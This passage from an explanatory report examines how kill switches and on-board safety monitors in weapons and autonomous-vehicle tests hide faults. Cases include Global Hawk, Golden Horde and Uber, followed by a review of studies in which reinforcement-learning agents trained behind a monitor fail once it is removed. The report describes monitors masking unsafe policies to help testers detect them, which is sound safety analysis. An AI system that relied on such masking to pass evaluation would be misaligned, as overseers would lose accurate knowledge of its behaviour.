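The Air Force suspended Global Hawk tests for six weeks, changed its frequency procedures and stopped using that signal system. A study for the encrypted replacement began in April 2000, but production equipment did not fly until July 2010, according to Tow's *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (2011). In November 2001, the old type of system destroyed a Strategic Target System missile 55 seconds after launch, while range staff were transferring control of its termination receiver from a ground station in Alaska to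 an aircraft. NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001) confirms that the missile was on course and under control.

Messages in the new system identify the range, the transmitter and the vehicle, and Tow and Arce describe a counter that helps the receiver reject false commands. This should prevent most accidents like the one in 1999, if staff load the right codes. A code shared by all Global Hawks might not have protected the one in the air, because the Nellis team was preparing for flights by the same type of drone.

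### A created failure: Golden Horde

Golden Horde was a US Air Force programme to develop bombs that could share information and divide targets among themselves after release. Engineers modified an existing guided weapon, the Small Diameter Bomb, by adding a seeker that could detect GPS jammers, a radio to link the bombs and a processor for the collaborative software. The software selected group behaviours, called "plays", from an approved list, within limits that a mission planner loaded before the flight.

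An F-16 released two of these bombs on 15 December 2020. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies* reports that the bombs established contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. They applied their preloaded rules, determined that the jammer was not the highest-priority target, and jointly identified the two targets that were. But someone had loaded the wrong software, so the collaborative system's guidance commands never reached the navigation system. Without the new target locations, both bombs flew to a preset fail-safe location.

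An ordinary Small Diameter Bomb could not have failed this way because it has no collaborative system to pass it new targets. The modification created the failure, but unlike the Global Hawk's termination receiver, it provided the capability under test. The laboratory had no plans to field the technology on this bomb, but a future weapon with the same design would need a similar connection, and its users could also load the wrong software. The laboratory did not specify whether the load was a test build or just the wrong version, so it is unclear whether a user could have made exactly the same mistake.

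A fail-safe location makes sense on a range because bombs without valid targets still have to land somewhere. In this test, it also kept the team from seeing whether the bombs would have reached the targets they had chosen. The engineers needed data from inside the weapons to tell whether the bombs had failed to choose targets or had chosen them and failed to steer, since the impact point alone would not have shown this. The laboratory called the flight successful, which was fair for the communication and target selection but not for the attack.

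The team corrected the problem quickly. It dropped four bombs on 19 February 2021 (*AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration*, 2021). Janes reported that the bombs communicated, synchronised and hit several ground targets, and that the test proved the software problem was solved. In May the team released six more from two aircraft and met its three objectives. These flights are good evidence that the engineers repaired the connection, but ten bombs are too few to establish how reliable it was.

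### A removed protection: Uber's test car

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added an experimental automated driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90, and a human operator was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

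Volvo had built the car with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could respond to pedestrians. They worked when a person drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's computer took control. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB this was partly because Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so each company's system might misread the other's signals. They also said the brake controller could not choose between conflicting commands from the two systems.

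Uber's own system was only a partial replacement. The Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted the NTSB's preliminary finding that emergency braking was off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". According to the final report, the system could still brake, but Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, and also limited how abruptly it could increase. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act. It then braked as hard as the limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The operator received no alert when the one-second pause began.

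The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her previous positions, so it failed to predict that she was crossing the road. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but the pause lasted until 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

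Removing the pause would have helped only a little. To keep the car's movements smooth, Uber had capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 metres per second cubed, so the braking needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. If the car had started braking immediately, at 43 miles per hour with 1.2 seconds left, it would still have been travelling at roughly 35 miles per hour at impact.

Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's path and walking speed. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. These results don't mean she had an 85 percent chance of surviving, because Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.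 When the simulated braking began, the car was also going slightly faster than 43 miles per hour, which the NTSB gives as the pedestrian feature's top speed. Even so, the system would have had a reasonable chance of preventing her death or making the impact much less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which left the operator with more to do and nobody else to notice a lapse. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed another layer of safety by disabling Volvo's systems without fully replacing them.

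Routine testing had not shown how much that layer mattered. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they often encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. As long as operators paid attention, the lack of automatic braking could go unnoticed.

Uber suspended testing on public roads and resumed in December 2018 with Volvo's warning and braking systems active. Its engineers moved Uber's radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority. They removed the one-second pause, quadrupled the limit on abruptness, and made the software remember an object's path when its classification changed. Uber also put two people in each car again and limited its tests to 25 miles per hour. The conflict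 between the two systems had been a real engineering problem, but the companies solved it within nine months of the crash. Engineers who add autonomy to an existing armed vehicle may also have to choose between solving such a conflict and switching off a protection.

### How often does this happen?

These cases show that test-only changes can do serious harm, but not how often they do. Each is well known because something went wrong and someone published an explanation. There is no count of tests in which the safety equipment worked properly and the fielded weapon behaved as expected from the tests.

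Even within one programme, the numbers are hard to interpret. Global Hawk's demonstration programme made 58 flights and lost one drone to its termination system, but people study it partly because of that loss, so its loss rate is weak evidence about other programmes. As of March 2011, Tow reported about 40 flight tests with the encrypted termination system and no failures. At 95 percent confidence, that record rules out only failure rates above about 7 percent.

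Published cases probably under-represent hidden faults in particular. When safety equipment destroys a drone, the test team sees it happen and an investigation follows. A fault that test equipment hides may not appear until the weapon is used in combat, and many weapons stay in storage until they are retired. The Mark 14's depth error came to light because submarines fired hundreds of torpedoes within a few months. During a long peace, a similar fault in a missile might never come to light, and an armed force that did find one might keep it secret.

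The cases also differ from a fielded autonomous weapon. The Mark 14 did not choose its targets, the Global Hawk was unarmed, and Uber was testing a car. Golden Horde comes closest, but its bombs could use only approved plays and the Air Force did not intend to field them. The same mechanisms could easily recur in an autonomous weapon, but these cases are a poor guide to how often they would. To estimate that, researchers would need to record the test-only changes on a large, unbiased sample of weapons, then follow the fielded versions long enough to find out what the tests missed.

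## What does a kill switch keep testers from seeing?

Suppose an armed drone on a test flight turns sharply and heads for the edge of the range. The range safety officer sends the termination command, and the drone crashes in the desert. Without the command, the drone might have corrected its course, crashed harmlessly a few kilometres further on, or attacked a truck on a public road. The flight has a censored outcome, meaning that nobody can find out how it would have ended because it was stopped early.

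Censoring, or losing the end of a flight because it was stopped early, does little harm when the cause has nothing to do with the weapon. If a thunderstorm closes the range halfway through a flight, the lost half would probably have gone much like the second half of any other flight. But safety officers usually stop a flight because the weapon looks dangerous. The missing endings therefore come mostly from the flights that looked worst, and the completed flights are a poor guide to how those would have ended.

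An officer can also act only on visible signs of trouble. A drone that flies smoothly to the wrong target, well inside the boundary, may finish its attack, and the testers will learn about the mistake. If it swerves or tumbles, the officer will probably stop it. Termination therefore mostly keeps testers from seeing what would happen after erratic flight begins, including whether the weapon's own software would have regained control.

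The number of stopped flights depends on the range as well as the weapon. The wreckage has to land inside the approved area, so the officer must stop the flight some distance before the boundary. On a small range, a weapon therefore has less room to recover from a swerve. Identical weapons tested at two ranges could have quite different numbers of stopped flights.

### Twelve stopped flights out of 200

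An invented example shows how much the stopped flights can matter. A team flies an autonomous weapon 200 times. Safety officers stop 12 flights, and the other 188 finish without a mishap, meaning the weapon hurts nobody and hits nothing it shouldn't. The team wants an upper limit on the mishap rate at 95 percent confidence, roughly the highest rate the results don't rule out.

If *n* flights produce no mishaps, the limit is the mishap rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 5 percent, the same calculation as for the 2,995 trials of a termination system. For small rates, the limit is very close to 3 divided by *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

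If the 12 terminated flights count as safe, there are no mishaps in 200 flights, and the upper limit on the mishap rate is 3/200, or 1.5 percent. If they are dropped, there are no mishaps in 188 flights, and the limit is 1.6 percent. If all 12 count as mishaps, the rule of three no longer applies. The limit is then the rate at which 200 flights would produce 12 or fewer mishaps only 5 percent of the time, which is about 9.5 percent.

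| Treatment of the 12 terminated flights | Mishaps counted | Upper limit on the mishap rate |
|---|---|---|
| All safe | 0 of 200 | 1.5% |
| Dropped | 0 of 188 | 1.6% |
| Three would have been mishaps | 3 of 200 | 3.8% |
| Six would have been mishaps | 6 of 200 | 5.8% |
| All mishaps | 12 of 200 | 9.5% |

The flights are the same in every row, but the highest limit is more than six times the lowest. Dropping the terminated flights means assuming that they would have gone as well as the others, which is hard to believe because someone stopped them for looking dangerous. Counting them all as mishaps is probably too harsh, since some of the weapons would have recovered or come down on empty ground, but it can't make the weapon look safer than it is.

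More flights would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but the team would still have to decide how to count the terminated ones. If the team flew 2,000 times and officers terminated 120 flights, the limit would be 0.15 percent with the terminated flights counted as safe and about 7 percent with all of them counted as mishaps.

### A safety record that includes the switch

The team could truthfully report 200 flights and no mishaps, but with a reliable kill switch, a very dangerous weapon would be almost as likely to produce that record as a harmless one. Assume that the switch works 99.9 percent of the time, the design target for American flight termination systems. If all 12 terminated flights would otherwise have killed someone, the chance of a clean record is 0.999¹², or 98.8 percent, compared with 100 percent if all 12 would have ended harmlessly.

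The test record covers the weapon and the switch together, but users may receive only the weapon. For example, the applicant for the Army's Kinetic Drone Defeat radio link expected to use that link on the test range but not in war. If such a weapon behaves dangerously on one flight in 50, a switch that fails once in a thousand attempts reduces the danger to people to about one flight in 50,000, but people near a weapon without the switch are still exposed on one flight in 50.

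Testers who understand this can still become too confident. With a kill switch available, they can reasonably fly software with a known fault, and the test's risk assessment will rightly list the switch as a reason to accept that fault. The danger comes if someone later reuses the assessment for the fielded weapon. Uber's test cars had a similar weakness, because the lack of automatic braking could go unnoticed as long as an attentive operator was ready to brake.

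Some fielded weapons will have their own stop command, but it may protect less well than the one on the test range. There, an officer watches a single weapon over a radio link that engineers checked before the flight. A soldier in combat may be watching several weapons, or have no working link to any of them.

### Flying out of contact

Agte and colleagues report that a range may end a flight when the telemetry link weakens or the termination signal fails. If a weapon can continue sensibly out of contact, testers may therefore never see it do so.

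Testers can still switch off the weapon's own data link. If that link is fully separate from the termination link, the weapon's software then receives no orders, and the test fairly shows how it responds. This works less well if the data link is also a backup means of termination, because switching it off removes one of the range's protections.

Some causes of lost contact are harder to reproduce because they would also cut the termination link. A weapon flying low behind a ridge loses contact with both its controller and the range's transmitter. Planners must keep it in view of a transmitter or pay for a relay aircraft, so the test may leave out the terrain that the weapon would use to hide. An enemy might jam a wide band of frequencies, but a jammer on the range has to spare the termination frequencies. A weapon's estimate of its position can also drift over time, and an error that appears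 an hour after the last contact won't show up in a test that keeps the weapon within the transmitter's reach.

Ranges can more easily deny a weapon signals other than the termination command. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and Northrop Grumman Conduct New AARGM-ER Live-Fire Test* (2026) describes a firing off California on 12 January 2026 in which a missile flew a difficult route without GPS. GPS and termination commands use widely separated frequencies, so a range can in principle block GPS without blocking the termination command.

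An autonomous flight termination system, which needs no radio link, is probably the best answer to this problem. But the inertial sensors in the units that Agte and colleagues describe cover only short periods without a good satellite signal. A long test without radio or GPS would make it hard for both the weapon and the termination system to track their position.

A drone that loses its link need not be destroyed. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Safety System (FSS) for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Operation* (2008) explored alternatives for drones that fly over populated areas, beyond the reach of local termination transmitters, and aimed to set a standard for recovering them safely from over the horizon. Recovery cuts the run short, as destruction does, but the testers get the aircraft and its recorders back.

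### Stopping a weapon that works

A false termination adds a failure to the record of a weapon that would have worked. The clearest case is from 1999, when a stray command from Nellis destroyed a Global Hawk. An evaluator who only counted lost aircraft would have blamed the design for that crash.

The test kit can also spoil a run by breaking. According to Agte and colleagues, a failure in any part of the telemetry and termination kit either prevents the launch or probably ends the flight. The team loses a day on the range in both cases, and also loses the weapon if the failure comes after release.

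Dropping a false termination from the results is reasonable if its cause had nothing to do with the weapon's behaviour. The transmitter at Nellis would have brought down a Global Hawk whether or not the aircraft was working properly. The case is less clear if a receiver lost its signal because the weapon banked steeply and turned its antenna away from the ground station, since the steep bank might itself have been a fault. The weapon's developer also has an interest in blaming the test kit. It would be fairer for the developer and the testers to agree before the flight on what evidence would show that a termination was false.

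### The AARGM-ER tests

The AARGM-ER is an American missile for attacking air-defence radars. It homes in on a radar's signals, then uses a small radar of its own to find the target even if the enemy switches the targeted radar off. An aircrew fires the missile, but it guides itself after release.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reviewed the missile's progress in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). According to DOT&E's *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile*, the Navy attempted three firings from an F/A-18F fighter at a target on the China Lake range that represented an enemy air-defence system. One firing succeeded. In the other two, the missile "exhibited performance discrepancies", and range safety staff terminated one of those missiles after release.

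DOT&E gives no more specific cause. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that a flight test in February 2025 failed because of a software problem. The programme blamed a lack of rigour in the contractor's software development and testing. GAO doesn't say whether this was the terminated flight or the other failure.

The missile succeeded in one of three firings if the terminated flight counts as a failure, and in one of two if it is dropped. DOT&E's wording suggests a fault in the missile rather than the termination system, so one in three is the better figure. Both figures come from far too few firings to estimate reliability. At 95 percent confidence, one success in three is compatible with a success rate from about 1 to 91 percent. The result also doesn't show how dangerous the terminated missile was, since it might have been about to fall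 on empty desert.

After the failures, the Navy fired no more missiles that year while it waited for corrections. DOT&E reports that problems in testing led to events that "yield limited or no data", which slowed the Navy's checks of its computer models of the missile against real results. The delay matters because testers depend on such models when they have few live firings. DOT&E found the data insufficient for even a preliminary judgement of the missile's effectiveness.

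DOT&E recommended more captive-carry flights before the firings resumed. On these flights, the missile stays attached to the aircraft while its electronics run, so nobody needs to terminate it. The flights are a cheap way to find some seeker and software faults, but they can't show how the missile steers after release.

Later firings went better. Programme officials told GAO that one in December 2025 was successful, and the January 2026 test without GPS also used an AARGM-ER. Even so, the Navy decided not to buy any for itself in fiscal year 2027. A spokesperson told TWZ that purchases would resume after the missile had completed its tests and software updates (*Navy Still Pushing To Field New AARGM-ER Radar-Busting Missile This Year*, 2026). The Navy still aimed to field it in September 2026. DOT&E expected formal operational testing to begin only after that, so aircrews could have the missile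 before the testers had filled the gaps.

### The case for keeping the switch

The best defence of the kill switch is that testers would not fly the riskiest runs without one. In three of the first four AARGM-ER firings of this kind, the Navy and Air Force arranged for the missile to fly from one range to a target on another, close to the minimum distance that the Navy requires it to cover. The switch may have kept testers from seeing the end of one flight, but officials are unlikely to have allowed such long flights with an unproven missile that nobody could stop.

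Safety rules can also prevent a test run altogether. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives the example of the Small Diameter Bomb II, a glide bomb that can find and attack moving targets. Because of safety limits on ranges over land, testers have never released it in operational tests from as far away as its requirements specify. A better termination system would not necessarily lift those limits. But the example shows that the alternative to a stopped run is often no run at all, which leaves testers without data on that part of the weapon's performance.

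Telemetry recorded before the kill switch stops a run can still show where the weapon was going, what target it had selected and whether its controls were responding. Engineers can sometimes also replay the run in simulation from its last recorded state.

Suppose that in the invented example, telemetry shows the weapon flying normally in five of the 12 terminated flights, and the engineers trace those terminations to the test kit. In four others, the weapon had locked on to something it should not have attacked, and the engineers count these as mishaps. The last three remain unclear. Dropping the five false terminations leaves 195 flights with four to seven mishaps, which puts the upper limit on the mishap rate between 4.6 and 6.6 percent. Without the telemetry, the limit could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 9.5 percent.

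The improvement depends on good data from the last seconds before the cut. That data may be the hardest to get, because a weapon that starts to tumble can turn its telemetry antenna away from the ground station just as the officer decides to stop it.

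## What happens when an on-board safety monitor is taken away?

In the invented example of 200 flights, the team knew which 12 flights safety officers had cut short. A safety monitor's interventions are harder to notice because it replaces a dangerous command with a safe one and lets the weapon fly on. All 200 flights could therefore end normally, even those in which the weapon's own software had issued a dangerous command.

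Removing the monitor before fielding would expose those choices. In simulation, some software trained with a monitor correcting it also never learned to stay safe unaided, and it failed much more often once the monitor was gone.

### How a monitor works

Engineers call the method run-time assurance. It starts from a list of limits, such as a boundary, a maximum speed or a minimum distance from other aircraft. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, write each limit as a function φᵢ(*s*) of the vehicle's state *s*, which includes its position and speed. The function is negative when the vehicle breaks the limit, and zero or positive otherwise. The admissible states are those that obey every limit:

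*A* = { *s* : φᵢ(*s*) ≥ 0 for every limit *i* }

A vehicle can be within all its limits and still be unable to avoid breaking one. Suppose a small drone is flying straight at a boundary at 20 metres per second and can slow down at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It needs 50 metres to stop. When it is 40 metres away, it is still on the right side of the boundary, but no command can prevent it from crossing.

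The monitor therefore has to act earlier. It works with a smaller safe set, *S*, which contains the states from which some series of commands can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on. For the drone, at distance *d* from the boundary, with speed *v* and maximum braking *a*, the condition is *h*(*s*) = *d* − *v*²/2*a* ≥ 0. With several limits, the safe set is:

*S* = { *s* : *h*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ 0 for every *i* }

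An explicit monitor uses a formula like this one. An implicit monitor has no formula for the safe set, so it simulates what would happen if a backup controller took over and checks that every predicted state is within the limits. Implicit monitors are easier to build for complicated vehicles, but the repeated simulation takes more computation.

Monitors also differ in how they intervene. A switching monitor, or simplex filter, predicts the state that the requested command *r* would lead to. If that state is outside the safe set, a backup controller takes over with its own command *b*. The command that the vehicle carries out, *u*, is then:

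*u* = *r* if the predicted state is in *S*, and *u* = *b* otherwise

The backup controller is usually simple and worse at the task, since its job is only to keep the vehicle safe. The alternative is a filter that makes the smallest safe change to the requested command:

*u* = the command *x* that minimises ‖*r* − *x*‖, subject to *B*ᵢ(*s*, *x*) ≥ 0 for every *i*

The conditions *B*ᵢ, called barrier constraints, keep the vehicle from leaving the safe set. For the drone, a switching monitor would do nothing until the last safe moment and then brake, while a smallest-change filter would reduce the requested speed at each step by only as much as needed to keep the drone in the safe set.

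Researchers use the names for on-board safety monitors loosely. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, reserves "run-time assurance" for monitors that switch to a backup and "safety filter" for those that change the software's commands as little as possible, whereas Hamilton and colleagues call both kinds "run-time assurance". The survey also warns that a filter can fail along with the software it supervises if both rely on the same corrupted camera feed or map.

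### TACE

TACE (Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments), the Johns Hopkins test system, puts a monitor on a drone for range tests. *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) describes two main on-board parts. The Watchdog is the safety monitor, and the Stimulator feeds simulated sensor data to the vehicle's software so that it can react to targets and aircraft that aren't there. The Watchdog communicates with the vehicle's software through a thin client, a small program that engineers tailor to each type of vehicle.

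By 2018 the Watchdog sat between the autonomy software and the autopilot, as Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues (2018), in *Taming the Terminator*, explain. A test with it runs in this order:

1. Before the flight, the test director sets the limits and chooses a response to each possible breach.
2. During the flight, the Watchdog checks the aircraft's telemetry against the limits.
3. When the aircraft breaks a limit, the Watchdog takes control away from the autonomy software and sends its own commands to the autopilot, for example to circle at a chosen point.
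4. The ground station receives a report of the breach, the response and which of the two is in control.
5. The director decides whether to resume the test, repeat the scenario or go on to another.

An operator can also use the aircraft's ordinary control link to fly it directly. Unlike the monitors that Hamilton and colleagues studied, the Watchdog responds after the aircraft has broken a limit, so the director has to set each limit some way short of the real hazard.

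At Edwards Air Force Base, engineers flew ten scenarios with Lynx aircraft, small enough to launch by hand. They ran the Watchdog and the autonomy software on separate processors so that a crash in one would not disable the other. In one scenario, two aircraft searched together for a simulated ground vehicle. When one found it, the other flew to join the first and came too close. The Watchdog made both abandon the task and sent them to separate holding points.

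Lutz and colleagues count these flights as a success, and they were a successful test of the Watchdog, which handled the breaches that the scenarios were designed to provoke. But the flights didn't show whether the autonomy software would have kept the two aircraft apart a moment later if the Watchdog had not intervened. Users would first encounter this masked behaviour if they received the aircraft without the Watchdog.

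TACE cannot guarantee safety, because its Watchdog enforces only the limits that the director thought to set and depends on accurate telemetry. Scheidt and colleagues nevertheless call its protection "guaranteed safe testing", based on flights with small drones at Aberdeen, Maryland. Ranges have still found the system useful. Bill D'Amico, one of the three engineers who proposed it, said in Barton's interview *Testing Without Being a Tester* (2025) that Edwards staff had used TACE-based testing in two Air Force autonomy programmes, Skyborg and Autonomy Prime.

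### Two drones with the same test record

A control policy is the rule software uses to choose a command from what it senses. In a monitored test, the vehicle carries out *F*(*s*, *r*), the monitor's output when the policy requests command *r* in state *s*. Two policies P and Q will therefore produce identical flights, apart from chance disturbances, if the monitor outputs the same command for both, so that *F*(*s*, P(*s*)) = *F*(*s*, Q(*s*)), in every state the flights reach.

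Two policies can produce the same flight under a monitor even if one is far more dangerous than the other. Suppose two drones approach the edge of the range. One commands a turn that is slightly too wide, and the other commands straight flight because it has chosen a target in the next valley. A switching monitor rejects both commands and flies the same backup turn. As long as the two policies also give the same commands whenever the monitor accepts them, the drones' tracks, speeds and impact points will match.

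A smallest-change filter can preserve more of the difference between requests, because its output depends on the request. But it still discards some information. If the maximum safe speed is 10 metres per second, the filter changes requests for 11 and for 30 to the same value, 10.

The test team can fix this by logging each requested command beside the command the vehicle carried out. They would then see that one drone was a few degrees off and the other was heading for the next valley. This takes little extra work if the team can read the requests before the monitor changes them.

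Even a complete log shows the first wrong decision but not where a series of them would have led. Once the monitor replaces a command, the vehicle is somewhere the policy didn't take it, and all later requests start from there. As with a terminated flight, a replay in simulation may show what would have happened.

TACE was designed to record what the autonomy software did and, eventually, why. In 2015 Scheidt and colleagues wrote that the work on recording reasons was unfinished and a significant challenge. Recording a request is much easier than explaining a decision, and the request is enough to tell the two drones apart.

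### 880 agents, with and without the monitor

The argument so far applies to any software, including hand-written software. Hamilton and colleagues asked whether learning makes the problem worse. They used reinforcement learning to train 880 agents, each a small neural network that controlled a simulated vehicle, and evaluated every agent both with the monitor on and with it off.

The agents had three tasks. The simplest was to keep a pendulum upright. The other two were to dock one spacecraft with another, in two dimensions and in three. The agent's spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from the other and had to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The monitor enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer, from about 0.5 metres per second at 150 metres to 0.4 at 100.

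Hamilton and colleagues tried four types of monitor, combining explicit or implicit safe sets with switching or smallest-change intervention. They also compared five training arrangements:

- no monitor, and no penalty for breaking a limit;
- no monitor, but a penalty for breaking a limit;
- a monitor, and no penalty when it intervened;
- a monitor, with a penalty when it intervened;
- a monitor, with the training data altered to show the corrected command as if the agent had chosen it.

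They ran the docking experiments with two learning algorithms: PPO, which learns from the current policy's own actions, and SAC, which also reuses older experience and explores more. Two docking tasks, four monitors, five arrangements and two algorithms make 80 combinations. The pendulum added eight more, with one monitor, four arrangements and the same two algorithms. For each of the 88 combinations, they trained ten agents from different random seeds, the numbers that start the random parts of training. They then evaluated each agent 100 times in each condition.

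The table gives the percentage of successful two-dimensional dockings for agents trained with PPO. The first number in each cell is with the monitor on, and the second is with it off.

| Training arrangement | Explicit switching | Implicit switching | Explicit smallest-change | Implicit smallest-change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no penalty | 60 / 47 | 73 / 27 | 61 / 37 | 49 / 20 |
| No monitor, penalty for breaking limits | 67 / 68 | 91 / 93 | 68 / 69 | 78 / 76 |
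| Monitor, no penalty | 85 / 83 | 92 / 34 | 96 / 23 | 96 / 19 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 88 / 89 | 73 / 46 | 93 / 80 | 95 / 77 |
| Monitor, corrected commands | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The third row has the largest drops. Agents trained with a smallest-change filter and no penalty docked 96 percent of the time with the filter on, but only about 20 percent of the time with it off. A team that tested them only with the filter on would have ranked them among the best in the study.

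Hamilton and colleagues call this dependence. They conclude that training with a monitor always carries some risk of it, and that it can happen only to agents that trained with one. But the agents in the first row had never trained with a monitor, and with implicit switching their success still fell from 73 to 27 percent when it was off. They can't have learned to rely on it. The monitor had been making up for their poor piloting, which is masking without dependence. An evaluator who sees only the drop can't tell masking from dependence, and the distinction makes no difference to how the fielded weapon performs.

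### When dependence did not form

Only some of the ten agents in an affected group came to depend on the monitor, so luck in training played a part. In two dimensions, agents that trained without a monitor but were penalized for breaking limits did about as well with the monitor off as on. So did agents that trained with an explicit switching monitor and were penalized for interventions. In three dimensions, agents penalized for interventions did about as well without the monitor whether it was explicit or implicit. Success was 94 percent with the explicit monitor on and 93 percent with it off, and 89 percent with the implicit monitor on and 92 percent with it off.

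The penalty did not always work, perhaps because it was small. An agent lost 0.001 points for each time step in which the monitor intervened and gained 1 point for docking. In the two-dimensional task with implicit switching, the monitor intervened on about 108 steps per run, so the penalties added up to roughly a tenth of the reward for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of a larger penalty for later work.

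Success rates can also hide agents' dependence on the monitor for safety. Agents trained with an explicit switching monitor and no penalty docked almost as often without the monitor (83 percent) as with it (85 percent), but without it they broke a safety limit on about 155 of the 230 time steps in an average run. Agents trained with a penalty broke one on about 1 step.

A monitor can also make a good agent look bad. In the three-dimensional task, agents trained with only a penalty for breaking limits docked 80 percent of the time on their own. Under an implicit smallest-change filter, they docked only 3 percent of the time because the filter intervened on every step. A test team that saw only the filtered runs would have rejected these agents.

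On the easy pendulum task, agents rarely depended on the monitor. The clearest exception was PPO with corrected commands. Those agents kept the pendulum within its limits for all 200 steps with the monitor, but for only about 65 steps without it. Hamilton and colleagues found that SAC agents depended on the monitor less often than PPO agents. That comparison is weak for docking, where SAC agents rarely succeeded even with the monitor. The reward values had been chosen with PPO in mind.

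Chance also affects the comparison between monitor types. The agents in the table's first two rows trained without a monitor, so their success without one should be about the same in every column, but it ranges from 20 to 47 percent in the first row and from 68 to 93 percent in the second. With only ten agents per group, the apparent advantage of explicit switching monitors could be partly luck. The drop from 96 to about 20 percent is more convincing because it compares the same agents with and without the filter, and because both smallest-change filters show a similar drop.

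These were small networks doing simple tasks in simulation, so the percentages don't predict how an armed drone would behave. They do show that a system can have a good record with a monitor and still behave very poorly without one.

### Removing the monitor in training and in use

Later studies removed the monitor at different stages, so they tested different things. *CBF-RL* (2025) trained robot controllers with a safety filter, then tested the finished controllers without it in 1,000 random environments. Controllers trained with the filter alone did markedly worse without it, while those also rewarded for safe behaviour could still reach the goal. This agrees with the finding that a penalty helps, and it is the most relevant comparison for a weapon that loses its monitor after testing.

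*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) describes another case in which the monitor, here a safety filter, is removed in use. The researchers wanted policies that could work without the filter, so they added a training term that taught the policies to reproduce its corrections. They then ran each policy for 100 episodes with no filter. Among the policies for vehicles that steer by accelerating, only two collided in the scenes used for training, and both had been trained without the extra term. Engineers can apparently train much of the monitor's effect into the policy, though a few hundred simulated episodes can't rule out rare collisions.

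In *Learning When to Act* (2026), Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues trained controllers to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, since longer waits save communication. When they disabled the safety monitor and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a simulated quadrotor. The cart and the quadrotor also strayed much further from their targets.

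The researchers call the monitor essential, but they appear to have trained new policies without it rather than removed it from finished ones. If so, the result shows that a monitor and its penalty help a policy to learn. It doesn't show how the original policies would have performed without the monitor, and some might have done perfectly well. In a more realistic quadrotor simulation, the monitor never intervened under normal conditions, so switching it off in those runs would have changed nothing.

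### Monitors for testing only, and monitors that stay

Many researchers never remove the monitor because they intend it to stay. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) acknowledges that an agent may come to depend on its filter, but adds that this is not a problem if the filter is also on during evaluation. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots used the same filter in training and deployment so that they would learn to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) found that policies performed worse when they did not train through their filter, because they had not adapted to its interventions.

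Theory also supports this approach. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a suitable filter need not limit how good the final policy can be. The proof covers the policy and the filter together. If a weapon keeps the same monitor in training, testing and use, its dependence on the monitor is therefore acceptable, like a pilot's dependence on a working altimeter, and the range test fairly represents what users will receive. The remaining risk is that the monitor fails or meets a situation that its limits don't cover.

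A policy can't have learned to depend on a monitor it never trained with, but a monitor that a range adds only for testing can still hide the policy's faults or cause new ones. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), researchers added filters to robot policies after training. One common type pushed the robot away from danger and into positions that the policy had not encountered in training, from which it struggled to recover. With a person in the workspace, the robot succeeded in 43 percent of runs with that filter and in 80 percent with one designed to keep it on its intended path.

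The worst combination for a tester is a monitor that is present in training and on the range but absent in use. The policy may have learned to depend on the monitor, and the range test will look good because the monitor is still there. A programme could end up in this position without deciding to, for instance if developers regard the monitor as part of the training software and range staff regard it as safety equipment. Keeping the monitor on the fielded weapon would remove this difference between the weapon tested and the weapon used.

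### The X-62A and its safety pilots

On the US Air Force's X-62A, a person can do the monitor's job. In 2020 an AI agent beat an expert human pilot in simulated dogfights at a contest held by the research agency DARPA. Developers later loaded an agent onto the X-62A, and *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that it flew multiple sorties against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons.

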